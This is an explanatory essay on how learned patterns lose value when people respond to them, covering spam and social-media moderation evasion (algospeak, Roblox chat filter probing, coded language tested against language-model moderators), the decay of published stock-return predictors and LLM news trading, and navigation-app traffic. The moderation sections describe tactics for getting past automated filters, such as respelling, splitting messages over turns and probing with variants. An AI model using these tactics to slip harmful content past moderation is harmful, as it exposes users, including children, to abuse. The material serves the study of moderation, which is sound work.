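Platforms that remove scam adverts, drug sales or hate speech train their filters on past posts. The people who write such posts usually learn before the platform does whether a disguise has worked, because they can see at once whether a post has been removed, while the platform may not learn of a post it missed unless a user reports it.

Suppose a filter learns that posts naming a certain drug are often adverts for it. Dealers see their posts disappear and start calling the drug by the name of a fruit. The new name spreads among buyers until moderators notice it and label some examples, and the filter learns to block that name too. The filter now also removes greengrocers' posts, and the dealers choose another word. Blocking the fruit's name is less useful than blocking the drug's name because far more people use it innocently. Moderation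 models that read a written policy can handle a new word without retraining, but only after someone has noticed it.

### What happened to email spam

Email filters went through this cycle before social media did. A common early type, naive Bayes, gave each word points according to how much more often it appeared in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocked a message if its total was too high. These filters worked well until spammers began padding their messages with harmless words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Once filters could recognise those tricks, spammers found others. Meanwhile, researchers generally treated spam as an unchanging problem, as Fawcett (2004) complained in *“In vivo” spam filtering*.

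Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that ordinary methods for dealing with drift did not fit this problem either. Those methods let the data change over time, but not in response to the filter. Dalvi and colleagues treated filtering as a game in which the spammer pays for every change to a message. Suppose a message is 3 points over the filter's limit, and the spammer can disguise any of three words:

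| Word | Points removed | Cost in lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | £1 |
| Second | 1 | £1 |
| Third | 3 | £4 |

If disguising the first two words of a message costs £2 and gets it past a spam filter, a spammer will do it whenever delivery is worth more than £2. The filter's designer can make the same calculation, predict what the disguised message will look like, and adjust the filter to catch it. In tests on spam, a filter designed this way greatly outperformed an ordinary one.

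Dalvi and colleagues' method mainly covers one move by each side and assumes that each knows the other's costs. It also assumes that the spammer knows exactly how the filter works. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and studied attackers who have to work out the filter's behaviour for themselves. Dalvi and colleagues hoped to make keeping a filter up to date faster and cheaper, but they did not expect their approach to end the contest and thought complete automation would never be possible.

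### How long a spam trick lasts

Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, ran six releases of the open-source filter SpamAssassin on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. Each release had several hundred rules for spotting particular tricks. The rules new to each release generally matched fewer tricks in spam sent after it came out. The only exception was the 2009 release, which was probably too recent for spammers to have reacted.

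The researchers also checked which release matched the most tricks in each message. The January 2007 release did so for more than 65 per cent of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30 per cent of the spam from 2007. Guerra and colleagues concluded that spammers were dropping tricks as soon as the filter could detect them. That is plausible, but the developers had written the rules by studying earlier spam, so the rules would have fitted the 2006 spam best even if spammers had changed their habits for another reason.

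Individual spam tricks had very different histories. Use of formatting code to disguise text began to decline slowly at the end of 2003. SpamAssassin did not release rules against it until June 2004, so something else, perhaps other filters, must have started the decline. Putting illegal characters in subject lines became more common after SpamAssassin began to detect it in 2003, and did not decline until after 2008.

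The share of rules dropped between releases gives a rough idea of how quickly the filter developers' knowledge expired. It is only rough because developers may also drop a rule that causes false alarms or that they have replaced with a better one. The July 2003 release dropped 53 per cent of the rules in the release from nine months earlier. The June 2009 release dropped 40 per cent of the rules in its predecessor, which was 29 months old, so turnover had slowed considerably.

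An earlier study by Pu and Webb sorted 495 of SpamAssassin's tests by how often spam triggered them over time. It classed 48 per cent of the tricks as dying out and 13 per cent as persisting, while the rest fluctuated or followed mixed patterns. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the analysis on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007 and classed 51 per cent as dying out and 31 per cent as persisting. The 51 per cent includes tricks that never appeared in the messages, so the share that died out was smaller. Irwin and Friedman also had to devise their own definitions, because Pu and Webb had not published theirs.

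Old tricks can also come back. The share of spam that best matched the 2007 release rose again in 2010, and Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers had noticed that the newer release was worse at detecting those tricks. Old rules can therefore be worth keeping. Some spammers never changed, perhaps because they were still using old mailing software. Sullivan, whom Guerra and colleagues cite, analyzed 2,500 spam messages and called the idea that spam is highly volatile a myth.

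Comparable figures for coded words on social media are harder to find. Spam rules are published with dates, but platforms rarely reveal when their filters began detecting a word, and a word may fall out of use simply because it goes out of fashion.

### Abusers, ordinary users and rumours

Spammers are organised abusers who make money from messages that get through, so they have a reason to keep testing the filter. Many people with no such financial motive also disguise their posts, so that they can talk about sex, death or their own identity on a platform they think will hide those subjects. On TikTok, for example, "unalive" often stands in for "die" or "dead". *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) gives "alphabet mafia" as a substitute for the LGBTQ+ community.

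In a 2023 study, Ella Steen, Kathryn Yurechko and Daniel Klug interviewed TikTok creators about this language, often called algospeak. The creators mainly wanted to reach their audience and avoid moderation they considered inconsistent and biased, as Zhao (2026) recounts in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*. They didn't need to hide their meaning from other people, so they could keep using a substitute after everyone had learned it.

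A third group tries to evade rules that may not exist. Zhao studied 200,913 videos from 96 YouTube channels that retell the plots of films in Chinese. At least 73 of the channels also operated on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where they usually had a much larger audience. Zhao extracted the captions with software, then used a language model and manual checks to build a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. Zhao counted only captions that replaced Chinese characters with Latin letters, so the count excludes emoji, omitted words and other substitutes.

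About 80 per cent of the channels altered words in this way, but only 15 per cent of the videos contained an altered word. Creators altered 5.5 per cent of words about killing, 4.3 per cent of words about poison or drugs and 3.5 per cent of words about weapons. They also altered 1.8 per cent of words such as "first" and "most". Chinese law bans absolute claims such as "the best" in advertising, and the creators apparently applied the ban to film plots too.

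Zhao then restored the original words in a 5 per cent sample of the captions and ran the sample through two commercial tools that creators use to check for sensitive language. Of the 171 words that creators had altered, at least one tool flagged 61, or 36 per cent. The tools produced thousands of warnings, most of them about words that creators had left alone. These results show that creators and the people who sell these tools often disagreed about what was forbidden. They do not measure how well the disguises worked, because the tools were given the restored words.

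Douyin's vice-president Liang Li has said that the restrictions apply to online selling, not to ordinary users, and that some supposedly banned words are only rumours. Creators still kept altering words, which Zhao attributes partly to a lack of trust. Creators have seen their viewing figures change without explanation, and a platform's denial does not explain those changes.

In videos that contained a paid advertisement, creators altered a share of words 1.3 percentage points lower than in otherwise similar videos, so money did not make them more cautious overall. They altered more of the absolute claims that platforms had explicitly warned about, but fewer of the words about drugs, police and weapons. Only 498 videos contained such advertisements, so they are a small part of the evidence.

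These three groups pose different problems for a filter. If a platform dropped a rule, ordinary users could stop avoiding it, but a spammer would welcome the change and keep spamming. Explaining the rules more clearly might reassure people who are avoiding imaginary ones, but would also help abusers find the limits. A filter that treated disguised words as a sign of abuse would catch thousands of harmless film summaries. Changing the filter may not change the language of people avoiding imaginary rules, because they are responding to what they have heard about the filter.

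### How people disguise a post

*“Newspaper Eat” Means “Not Tasty”* (2026), which presents a collection of 7,744 Chinese online reviews, distinguishes coded language from dialect and jargon. Outsiders may not understand any of the three, but only writers of coded language hide their meaning deliberately. They may change a word's spelling but leave it recognisable, or replace it with another word or a picture that readers have to interpret.

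*Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) found that TikTok users combine tactics across writing, speech and video. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) lists 14 tactics used on Chinese social media, including turning text into an image. The users surveyed thought satire, acronyms and words that sound alike worked best, but the survey did not test the tactics. Satire is especially hard for a filter to catch because the writer doesn't have to change any words.

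Moderation systems can also detect a disguised word when creators hide it in one medium but not another. The film channels in Zhao's study altered their captions but not their narration, so a system that compared the two could recover a hidden word without having seen the code before. This comparison would be less useful against creators who alter their speech too.

Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, observed people adapting to a filter in real time. They recorded about two million public chat messages from four games on Roblox, a platform popular with children. Roblox's filter replaces forbidden text with symbols before a message appears, and it had masked some or all of the text in 4 per cent of the messages. They then studied 94 users whose messages the filter had repeatedly masked, reading 12,612 messages in all.

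These users often tried again within a few lines. They changed the spelling, reworded the sentence or, most often, spread the message over several turns. Some tried one variant after another to find out what the filter would allow. This is a simple version of the learning that Lowd and Meek described, and each test took only a few seconds. The study included only people whose messages the filter had masked at least seven times, so it doesn't show how common this behaviour is among Roblox's users.

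Some users tried to move the conversation to another app. This is a form of displacement, and when it works, it also prevents the platform from learning from the rest of the conversation. If an adult persuades a child to continue talking elsewhere, Roblox can see the first few messages but not what they led to.

A filter that checks one message at a time will miss a meaning spread over five messages. Kaushik and Hasan recommend judging whole conversations, but acknowledge that doing so for everyone could take too much computing power. A small number of users had sent most of the masked messages, so Kaushik and Hasan suggest reserving the closer checks for people the filter has repeatedly caught. This would rely on a record of who keeps trying to evade the filter, which stays useful longer than knowledge of any code word.

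### When the filter catches innocent posts

In *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025) tried to keep a list of hateful words up to date automatically. An older hate-speech model was 90 per cent accurate on its original data but 76 per cent accurate on a newer set of posts. Some of that drop may come from differences between the two datasets other than their age.

Their method starts with 749 known toxic words and searches newer posts for words that appear in similar contexts. This can find a new insult or a deliberate misspelling before anyone has added it to a list. But when the researchers checked the candidates by hand, they discarded 36 per cent as harmless or irrelevant.

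Mistakes in the starting list can spread to the terms the method suggests. One public list of hateful terms included "India", which some people use as an insult but which nearly always means the country. If the researchers had left it in, the method could have suggested the names of other countries. They removed such words before combining the updated list with a language model. The combination reached an accuracy of up to 95 per cent, but people still had to check the words at the start and end of the otherwise automatic process.

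Kaushik and Hasan had a similar problem when they used a language model to search Roblox chats for unsafe messages that the filter had missed. The best of the four models they tried found 71 per cent of the unsafe material in a hand-labelled test, but only 31 per cent of what it flagged was unsafe. That was acceptable for researchers who planned to read the results anyway. A platform that used the model to block messages would block about two safe conversations for each unsafe one.

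### Hate speech that changes over time

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested how 20 language models handled changes in hateful language. In the first experiment, which used Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, most models' F1 scores fell over time for hateful posts but rose for harmless ones. GPT-4o, which did best overall, fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on hateful posts. The researchers suggest that models rely too much on older meanings of words. "Gammon", for example, used to mean only ham but has become a political insult in Britain.

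The scores also depend on how common hateful posts are, as they did in the malware tests. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, never correctly identified a hateful post. If it labelled every post harmless, its scores imply that hateful posts made up about half of the sample in 2017 but only 29 per cent in 2022. On that assumption, GPT-4o caught about 80 per cent of the hateful posts in both years, and wrongly flagged about 30 per cent of harmless posts in 2017 and 36 per cent in 2022. By the same calculation, mT0-large, the paper's example of the decline, caught just under half of the hateful posts in both years. Most of the apparent decline in GPT-4o and mT0-large therefore probably comes from the smaller share of hateful posts in the sample.

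The second experiment avoids this problem by comparing 341 Reddit sentences with copies in which one word was replaced by a recent coinage that left the meaning the same. A model that handles the coinage correctly should give both versions the same label. Six of the 20 models changed their label more than 10 per cent of the time, and the worst did so 16 per cent of the time. GPT-4o changed its label 9 per cent of the time. Perspective API, a commercial tool for detecting toxic comments, did so only 3 per cent of the time and was also the best at identifying hate speech in these sentences.

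The new words were general ones such as "doomscrolling", so people had not invented them to evade a filter. Words chosen to evade one would probably cause more errors. A low rate of change in a model's labels is not always a good sign, because a model that labels everything harmless has a rate of zero.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also tested four versions of a model from successive rounds of adversarial training, in which developers collect examples designed to fool a model and then train it on them. None of the later versions did better than the first on the dated Reddit posts, which suggests that this training did not prepare the model for future language. The first version averaged 0.598, and the next three averaged 0.553, 0.564 and 0.592. The first version also changed its label least often when a new word appeared, at 3.5 per cent compared with 6.5 per cent for the fourth.

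One likely reason is that the invented attacks were unlike the language people later used. The result is a reason to doubt that simulated opponents can replace deployment experience. However, it comes from one family of fairly small models, and a test on ordinary hate speech may not measure skills that would help against someone deliberately attacking the filter.

Scores on fixed tests did not predict how well models handled changing language. Models that ranked highly on four standard hate-speech tests tended to rank slightly lower on the dated posts, but with only 20 models this could easily be due to chance. A platform that chose its filter by a standard test score would have learned little about how it would handle new language.

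### What newer models can recognise

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested three 2026 models on 2,000 posts, dated October 2025 to May 2026, from TikTok and Bluesky, a smaller social network. Two trained annotators had marked coded language in 45 per cent of the posts. Each model saw four examples, then judged whether each post contained coded language.

The researchers repeated the test after giving the models a description of 11 broad methods people use to hide meaning, such as respelling a word, replacing it with one that sounds similar, or describing something without naming it.

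| Model | Accuracy without the description | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% |

Two older kinds of classifier, trained on some of the posts and tested on posts collected with different search terms, reached only 68 per cent. Labelling every post as uncoded would have scored 55 per cent. The large models did much better with four examples than the older classifiers did with well over a thousand. Cotra expected this kind of transfer to reduce the need for real-world data, since a model that has learned a lot about language in general can often work out new coded language from its context.

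The description's benefit suggests that experience can last longer if it concerns methods of evasion rather than specific words. A list of banned words becomes less useful whenever people replace one of them, but the observation that people substitute words that sound alike remains true. The researchers needed no new broad category when they checked their description against 300 held-out posts. The description also gave the best results on 800 Chinese reviews, although nobody had adapted it to Chinese. But a poor description can do harm. One that an earlier study developed for Chinese nicknames lowered all three models' accuracy on the English posts.

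The task is harder than accuracy on whole posts suggests. When the models had to point out each coded expression, they found only 59 to 66 per cent of them, even with the description. The researchers collected some of the posts by searching for known coded terms, so the newest codes may be underrepresented. Moderators must also tell a coded drug advert from a teenager's coded account of a bereavement, and the test did not measure whether models could do this.

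### What a disguise costs the person using it

A spammer who garbles a sales pitch enough that no filter can read it may also make it unreadable to customers. Dalvi and colleagues include this drawback in their game. If it is large enough, it limits how far spammers will go to evade a filter, and the filter can work without recognising every possible code.

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, measured the tradeoff for misinformation about COVID-19. They wrote 20 false statements and disguised them in seven ways, each at five strengths, to produce 700 messages. Seven language models then judged whether each message was misinformation and tried to recover its original wording, as a proxy for whether a human reader would understand it.

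Messages with code words became hard for models to understand before they escaped detection. In the study's fitted curves, about one code word per message, and sometimes less, was enough to make a model miss the meaning half the time, while getting half of the messages past detection took between 1.7 and 3.7 code words, depending on the model. GPT-4o-mini could usually recover the words from simple respellings, but it still flagged more than 80 per cent of the messages at the highest strength of respelling.

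With another kind of disguise, however, four of the seven models began missing most of the forbidden messages while they could still recover most of the words. Fillies and colleagues suggest that detecting a forbidden message and reconstructing its words rely on partly different clues. A platform might be able to exploit this by asking a model to decode a post first and then judge the decoded text.

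Human readers may behave differently from the models in this experiment. The models had not seen each code before, but a human audience can learn one from earlier posts, replies and friends. As the code becomes familiar, the writer loses fewer readers. The platform can use many of the same posts to update its filter, so a code aimed at a large public is most useful after its audience has learned it and before the filter can detect it. The length of that period depends on how fast the platform gathers examples, and the experiment could not measure it.

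Readers don't notice some of the disguises that writers use to evade moderation. In *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, Agarwal and Falade (2026) picked out 13,780 highly evasive posts from 721,236 Reddit discussions about climate. Audiences of every kind could recognise a harmful idea under a milder name. But when posters misused scientific terms, only expert audiences saw through it, and the estimated harm to them was 16.5 per cent lower. A language model estimated the harm, and its estimates agreed fairly well with experts' judgements, but the study did not measure the posts' actual effects on readers. If this account is right, laypeople can still follow the misleading argument, so the writer loses no audience by using the jargon. User reports would not help the filter much, because people who are misled have no reason to report the post.

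Coded language is also harder to detect when fewer people need to understand it. Someone selling fake medicine needs thousands of strangers to understand the advert, so a moderator can learn the code by reading the advert as a customer would. Two people arranging a drug sale can agree on a code in private, use it a few times and replace it before a platform has enough examples to learn from.

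## How trading erodes profitable patterns in financial markets

A pattern in share prices stops being profitable for a trader once rivals learn it, just as a coded word stops protecting a drug dealer once moderators learn it. This happens even if the rivals only want the same profit and have no wish to harm the trader.

Suppose shares in companies that win a certain kind of contract usually rise from £100 to £103 over the following month. The first trader to notice buys at £100 and makes £3 a share before costs. As others notice, their buying pushes the price to £101 on the day of the announcement, then to £102. If it costs 80p to buy a share and sell it again, the trade stops being worthwhile at £102.20. The last 80p of the rise may persist for years, because nobody can make money from it. A model trained on the early years would still forecast a £3 rise, although most of it now happens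 before a trader using the model can buy.

### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas gave a well-known warning about the statistical models that governments used to compare policies. These models included rules for how people behave, such as how much of a tax cut they spend, and economists estimated those rules from past data. Lucas pointed out that people's behaviour depends partly on the policy in force, so changing the policy changes the rules too. A model fitted under one policy therefore can't reliably predict what will happen under another. If past tax cuts were temporary and people saved most of the money, the model will underestimate how much they spend after a permanent cut.

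Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, gave the other warning in 1975, when writing about control of the money supply. He said that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern is better known, and Zhang (2025) repeats it in *Trading with the Devil*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

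Lucas explained why people's behaviour changes when policy does, and suggested modelling their aims and constraints, which should stay the same under a new policy. Goodhart described how a statistical pattern breaks down when an authority tries to use it for control, but did not attribute the breakdown to a single cause.

Suppose share prices tend to rise after executives buy shares in their own company. If a regulator changes how long executives must hold their shares, they will buy for different reasons, and the old records won't predict how prices move after the new purchases (the Lucas critique). If a board tries to lift the share price by paying bonuses to executives who buy shares, the purchases stop being a sign of confidence (Goodhart's law).

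When outside traders start buying as soon as an executive's purchase becomes public, the price jumps at once and the later rise shrinks. The executives have changed nothing, and their purchases may be as good a sign as ever. Neither warning quite describes this, which is a performative effect. *Performative Prediction* recounts that this kind of effect led the economist Oskar Morgenstern to argue in 1928 that published economic forecasts invalidate themselves.

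### What happened to 97 published predictors

Finance journals have published many company characteristics that seemed to predict share returns, and the publication dates show when other people could learn of them. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 of these predictors. For each one, they ranked companies by the characteristic and calculated the monthly profit from buying the fifth expected to do best and betting against the fifth expected to do worst. They then compared this profit across three periods.

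| Period | Average monthly return | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered by the original study | 0.582% | |
| Later years, before publication | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.264% | 58% |

The averages imply falls of 31 and 55 per cent. The estimated falls differ slightly because they come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier returns.

The middle period, between the end of the data and publication, averaged 56 months and makes it possible to separate luck from trading. Researchers who test many characteristics will find some that did well by chance, and that luck should disappear as soon as the original data end. People can't trade on a discovery until they know about it, so the fall in returns during the middle period is mostly due to luck. The further fall after publication is mostly due to trading.

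Some investors read drafts before publication, so McLean and Pontiff estimate that, of every £100 a predictor earned in the original data, luck accounted for at most £26 and traders competed away at least £32. The other £42 remained after publication.

The extra return from some predictors might also have been compensation for risk. If certain shares earn more because they do badly in recessions, investors who learn of the extra return may still not want them, so publication should not change it. The fall in returns after publication suggests that many of the 97 predictors had instead identified mispriced shares.

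Trading became much cheaper over these decades, which could have reduced the returns to every predictor, published or not. But after McLean and Pontiff removed the changes common to all predictors in a given month, returns still fell by 53 per cent after publication. They also found two changes that luck doesn't explain: after publication, people traded the relevant shares more, and short sellers, who profit when a price falls, concentrated more on the shares with low predicted returns.

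Prices took a while to respond. In the first two years after publication, returns were no lower than just before it. By the third and fourth years, they were more than 0.4 points a month below their original level. Estimates for single years are noisy, and the drop was smaller in the fifth year, but prompt readers of the journals seem to have had some time to profit.

### Luck, publication or cheaper trading

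Later researchers have mostly confirmed that returns fall, but they disagree about the cause. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, argue that some decline should be expected on statistical grounds. Most characteristics predict nothing, so when one appears to earn 0.6 per cent a month, the best guess of its true return is lower. They found that 82.4 per cent of predictors still earned a risk-adjusted return distinguishable from zero. A predictor can pass that test even if its return has halved, so this result does not contradict McLean and Pontiff. The actual decline was also somewhat larger than their statistical model predicted, so trading may explain some of it. Two of the three researchers work at AQR, an investment firm that may use similar strategies.

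Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, more directly challenge the idea that publication is the main cause of decay. They used a computer to search 29,000 accounting ratios for ones that predicted returns in the same years the published studies covered. After those years, the published predictors kept 53 per cent of their original returns and the computer's ratios kept 51 per cent. If publication were the main cause, the unpublished ratios should have kept more of their returns than the published predictors did.

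But traders can search company accounts too, so they may already know about an unpublished ratio. Another result from Chen and colleagues suggests that luck can't be the whole explanation either. They picked the 20 accounting signals that had worked most reliably from 1963 to 1980. On average, the returns from these signals did not fall between 1981 and 2004, but then dropped to about 40 per cent of their original level. If the early returns had been due to luck alone, they would have fallen from 1981, so something about the market must have changed later.

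Falck, Rej and Thesmar (*Why and how systematic strategies decay*, 2021) tried to predict which of 72 strategies would decline most in performance after publication. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies. The ratio fell by 43 per cent on average after publication. Signs that a strategy had fitted chance patterns in the original data helped to predict the fall, but measures of how easily traders could exploit the strategy added almost nothing.

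Falck and colleagues found that a strategy's year of publication was the best single predictor of how much of its Sharpe ratio it lost. Each year, newly published strategies lost about five percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than those published the year before. Traders may have been reacting faster, or researchers may have been searching harder and publishing more flukes. The study included no strategies published after 2010, so language models did not contribute to the trend.

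Differences between markets are harder to explain by luck. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, tested 241 patterns in 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. They suggest that obstacles to trading preserve the patterns elsewhere.

Cheaper trading could explain a decline in returns even if traders had learned nothing new. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, divided the returns of about 200 published strategies by date and company size. They classed as larger the companies that make up the top 90 per cent of the market's value, roughly the biggest 3,000.

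| Median monthly return | To 2005 | After 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | 0.48% | 0.19% |
| Larger companies | 0.26% | 0.07% |

The median return fell by 60 per cent across all companies and by 73 per cent among the larger ones, whose shares cost less to trade. Even small trading costs would wipe out the remaining 0.07 per cent. The strategies that did best among larger companies may have been lucky, since the strategies' results differed by hardly more than chance would produce. After adjusting for luck, Chen and Welch put the best strategy's monthly return at 0.06 per cent instead of 0.66. They conclude that the patterns were real but that investors have "traded away" most of their value. Their comparison can't show how much of this came from publication and how much from faster, cheaper trading, because both came in the same decades.

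### How long it takes to notice

A trading firm sees the price move within a day or a month, so it doesn't have to wait for complaints as a bank does. But chance affects each result so much that the firm needs many results to tell whether a strategy's profit is more than luck. By a standard rule of thumb, a strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of S needs about (2/S)² years of results.

The strategies that Falck and colleagues reproduced had an average Sharpe ratio of 1.15 in the original data. At that ratio, it takes about three years of returns for a strategy's average return to be two standard errors above zero. If the ratio falls by 43 per cent, to 0.66, it takes about nine years. Chen and Welch found a median ratio of 0.11 among larger companies after 2005, and at that level it takes more than 300 years.

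As a pattern fades, it therefore takes longer to tell whether any of it is left. Extra computing power can't produce more months of trading, and old records don't show whether the pattern still works. This is one of the clearest cases in which the pace of real events limits learning. The limit applies mainly to slow strategies. A firm that makes thousands of small, unrelated bets a day might have a Sharpe ratio of 10 and would need only about two weeks to tell.

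### Trading on news with language models

Language models gave traders a new way to profit from news, and the profit seems to have shrunk quickly. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4, released that year, whether each headline was good or bad for a company's shares. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024, all later than the model's training data. For overnight news, the model's answers matched the direction of the first price move on 93 per cent of days.

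Nobody could trade on that first move, because it was over by the time the market opened. But prices often kept drifting the same way for a day or two, especially for small companies and after bad news. Buying shares after good headlines and betting against them after bad ones earned an average of 0.34 per cent a day before costs. The strategy's annualised Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last three months of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024.

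Lopez-Lira and Tang call this suggestive evidence that the spread of language models made the market more efficient, but accept that other changes in the market may have contributed. The Sharpe ratios for part-years are also imprecise, because chance typically shifts a ratio based on three months of returns by about 2 and one based on five months by about 1.5. The difference between the first and last ratios is probably real, but the difference between 2023 and 2024 could easily be due to chance.

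The timing fits only partly, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and so can't explain most of the drop between late 2021 and 2022. However, Lopez-Lira and Tang cite research showing that hedge funds and other asset managers sharply increased their use of generative AI during 2022.

Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, ran a stricter test on large American companies, using news from January to July 2026. They fixed their methods in advance and looked at the 2026 results only once. Their main measure was the correlation between a model's forecasts and the price moves that followed, across companies on a given day. For three commercial models, this correlation was about 0.075 for the move from the previous day's close to the open, and about zero for the rest of the day. The models' forecasts distinguished good news from bad, but prices already reflected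 the news by the time a trader could buy at the open.

The researchers hid the companies' names, but the commercial models could still identify the right company out of four in 62 to 74 per cent of cases. All the models were released after the test period, so their training data might have included some of what happened. That could have inflated their scores, which makes their failure to predict the rest of the day more convincing.

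Dehkordi and colleagues also trained a model on news and returns from 2024 and 2025. The correlation between its predictions and the whole day's move was 0.065 in the last quarter of 2025 and 0.020 in the 2026 test. The signal may have weakened by about two thirds within months, but part of the first figure may have been luck, because the researchers had used the 2025 results to choose among versions of their method. This experiment has no publication date that could help separate luck from a real decline.

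It doesn't show that AI made prices react faster, either. Researchers had already found in 1984 that prices responded to company news within minutes. Lopez-Lira and Tang found the most persistent drift among small companies, which the 2026 test left out, so comparing the two studies can't show how the same signal changed over time.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, give a half-life of 18 months for a trading signal, compared with five to seven years before AI. These figures come from a mathematical model, not market measurements. In the model, a signal naturally fades by 1.2 per cent a month, which gives a half-life of about 58 months. To shorten the half-life to 18 months, AI traders must add about 2.6 percentage points to the monthly rate. The size of that addition depends on assumptions about how many investors use AI and how similar their forecasts are. Meng and Chen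 checked the model against simulated portfolios and simulated fund returns. McLean and Pontiff, who used real returns, knew of no theory that predicted how long decay should take or what shape it should have.

The assumption that AI forecasts are alike is plausible. Zhang points out that training a large model from scratch is too expensive for most firms, so many adapt the same few models. These firms may then compete for the same profits, even if each believes its strategy is unique.

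### A lost edge can mean a better price

In the contract example, the early traders' profit disappeared because the share price reached £102.20 on the first day instead of taking a month. People who sold their shares that day got a fairer price. McLean similarly told Fortune (2012) that trading on published research brings prices "more in line with fundamental values" and so makes the strategy less profitable. The firm's experience has gone stale because market prices now reflect what the firm knew.

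The ability to interpret news has lasted better than the profit from trading on it. GPT-4 had no special training in finance, but its strategy for overnight news had a Sharpe ratio of 2.97 over the whole period. The best of the systems that Lopez-Lira and Tang retrained every month on recent price moves reached 2.53. On the smaller set of news released during trading hours, the ratios were 2.63 and 1.71. GPT-4 therefore did better without needing fresh market data. The older GPT-3.5 reached only 1.66 on overnight news, so a firm that kept last year's model could have fallen behind even if the model still read headlines as well as before.

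Prices that adjust faster are not always more accurate, though. If many firms rely on similar models, they can make the same mistake and push a price away from its proper value. They may also rush to sell at once. Meng and Chen give the example of the Flash Crash of May 2010, when a large sell order set off a chain of automated trades that wiped about $1 trillion off share values within minutes. Traders would lose money in such an episode without making prices more accurate.

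Competition is also unlikely to remove every profit. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that if prices already reflected all available information, nobody would pay to gather it, and prices would then stop reflecting it. Some reward therefore has to remain for those who gather information. A trading firm can keep earning money this way, but only if it keeps finding new information.

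Narayanan doubted that an AI could keep an edge in business over rivals with the same AI, and this doubt applies even more strongly to trading. In their conversation, Cotra agreed that succeeding gets harder as rivals adopt AI, since an AI starting a business would be competing against teams of people who also have AI. But she thought such a world would still be very different for people, who might be unable to compete without AI advice. Some chief executives might keep the title while the AI made the decisions. Narayanan expected that too, but gradually over decades, and compared competing without AI to trying to run a company today without the internet.

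If every trading firm used an excellent model, their average profit from forecasting might be close to zero, yet any firm that gave up its model would lose money to the others. Trading profits, like a bank's fraud losses, are therefore a poor measure of whether AI has hit a speed limit. To see the models improve, an observer would have to look at how quickly and accurately prices respond to news.

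## How road users respond to route guidance and automated cars

A quick route, like a profitable trade, loses its advantage when too many people take it. Road users may also drive or walk differently near self-driving cars once they learn how those cars behave.

### Two roads into town

Suppose 1,000 drivers travel into a town every hour. The main road takes 10 minutes when empty, plus a minute for every 50 cars on it. A longer road over the hills always takes 25 minutes.

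If an app reports that the main road is clear and everyone takes it, the road fills and the trip takes 30 minutes. If the app then recommends the hill road to everyone, the main road empties and the app sends them all back. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, found similar swings in a mathematical model of drivers who use live traffic data to choose between highways. They proposed regulating how quickly drivers react to congestion.

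An app that has learned how drivers respond can send 750 of them to the main road and 250 over the hills. Both routes then take 25 minutes, so the app's forecast is correct and nobody can save time by switching. Traffic researchers call this a user equilibrium. In this example, drivers are no better off than if the main road were closed.

The system optimum is the split with the lowest total travel time. Here, 375 drivers use the main road, where the trip takes 17.5 minutes, and 625 use the hill road. The average trip falls from 25 minutes to 22.2. But each driver on the hill road could save more than seven minutes by ignoring the advice, so the split won't last unless someone can enforce it. The app can't remove this conflict between each driver's interest and the group's by collecting more data.

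Most of the saving would appear even if drivers were only partly selfless. If each driver gave the delay they cause others half the weight of their own, 500 would take the main road and the average would be 22.5 minutes, achieving eight ninths of the possible improvement. Çolak, Lima and González also found, in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, that central routing could save considerable time with only a moderate concern for the social good.

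### What navigation apps did to traffic

In a simulation in *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design* (2017), traffic moved from freeways to smaller main roads as more drivers used routing apps. At about 17 per cent app use, travel times evened out and drivers reached a user equilibrium. The smaller roads handled the extra cars less efficiently because they had traffic lights and stop signs.

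In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024), Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome using real recommendations from Google Maps, TomTom and other services. When every driver followed the advice, traffic used up to 14 per cent fewer stretches of road than when nobody did. The effect on carbon dioxide emissions varied widely. In heavy traffic in Milan, universal use of Google Maps or TomTom cut emissions by 19 to 22 per cent. In Rome, most services reduced emissions when few drivers used them, but four of the six eventually raised emissions as use grew, Bing Maps by 9 per cent.

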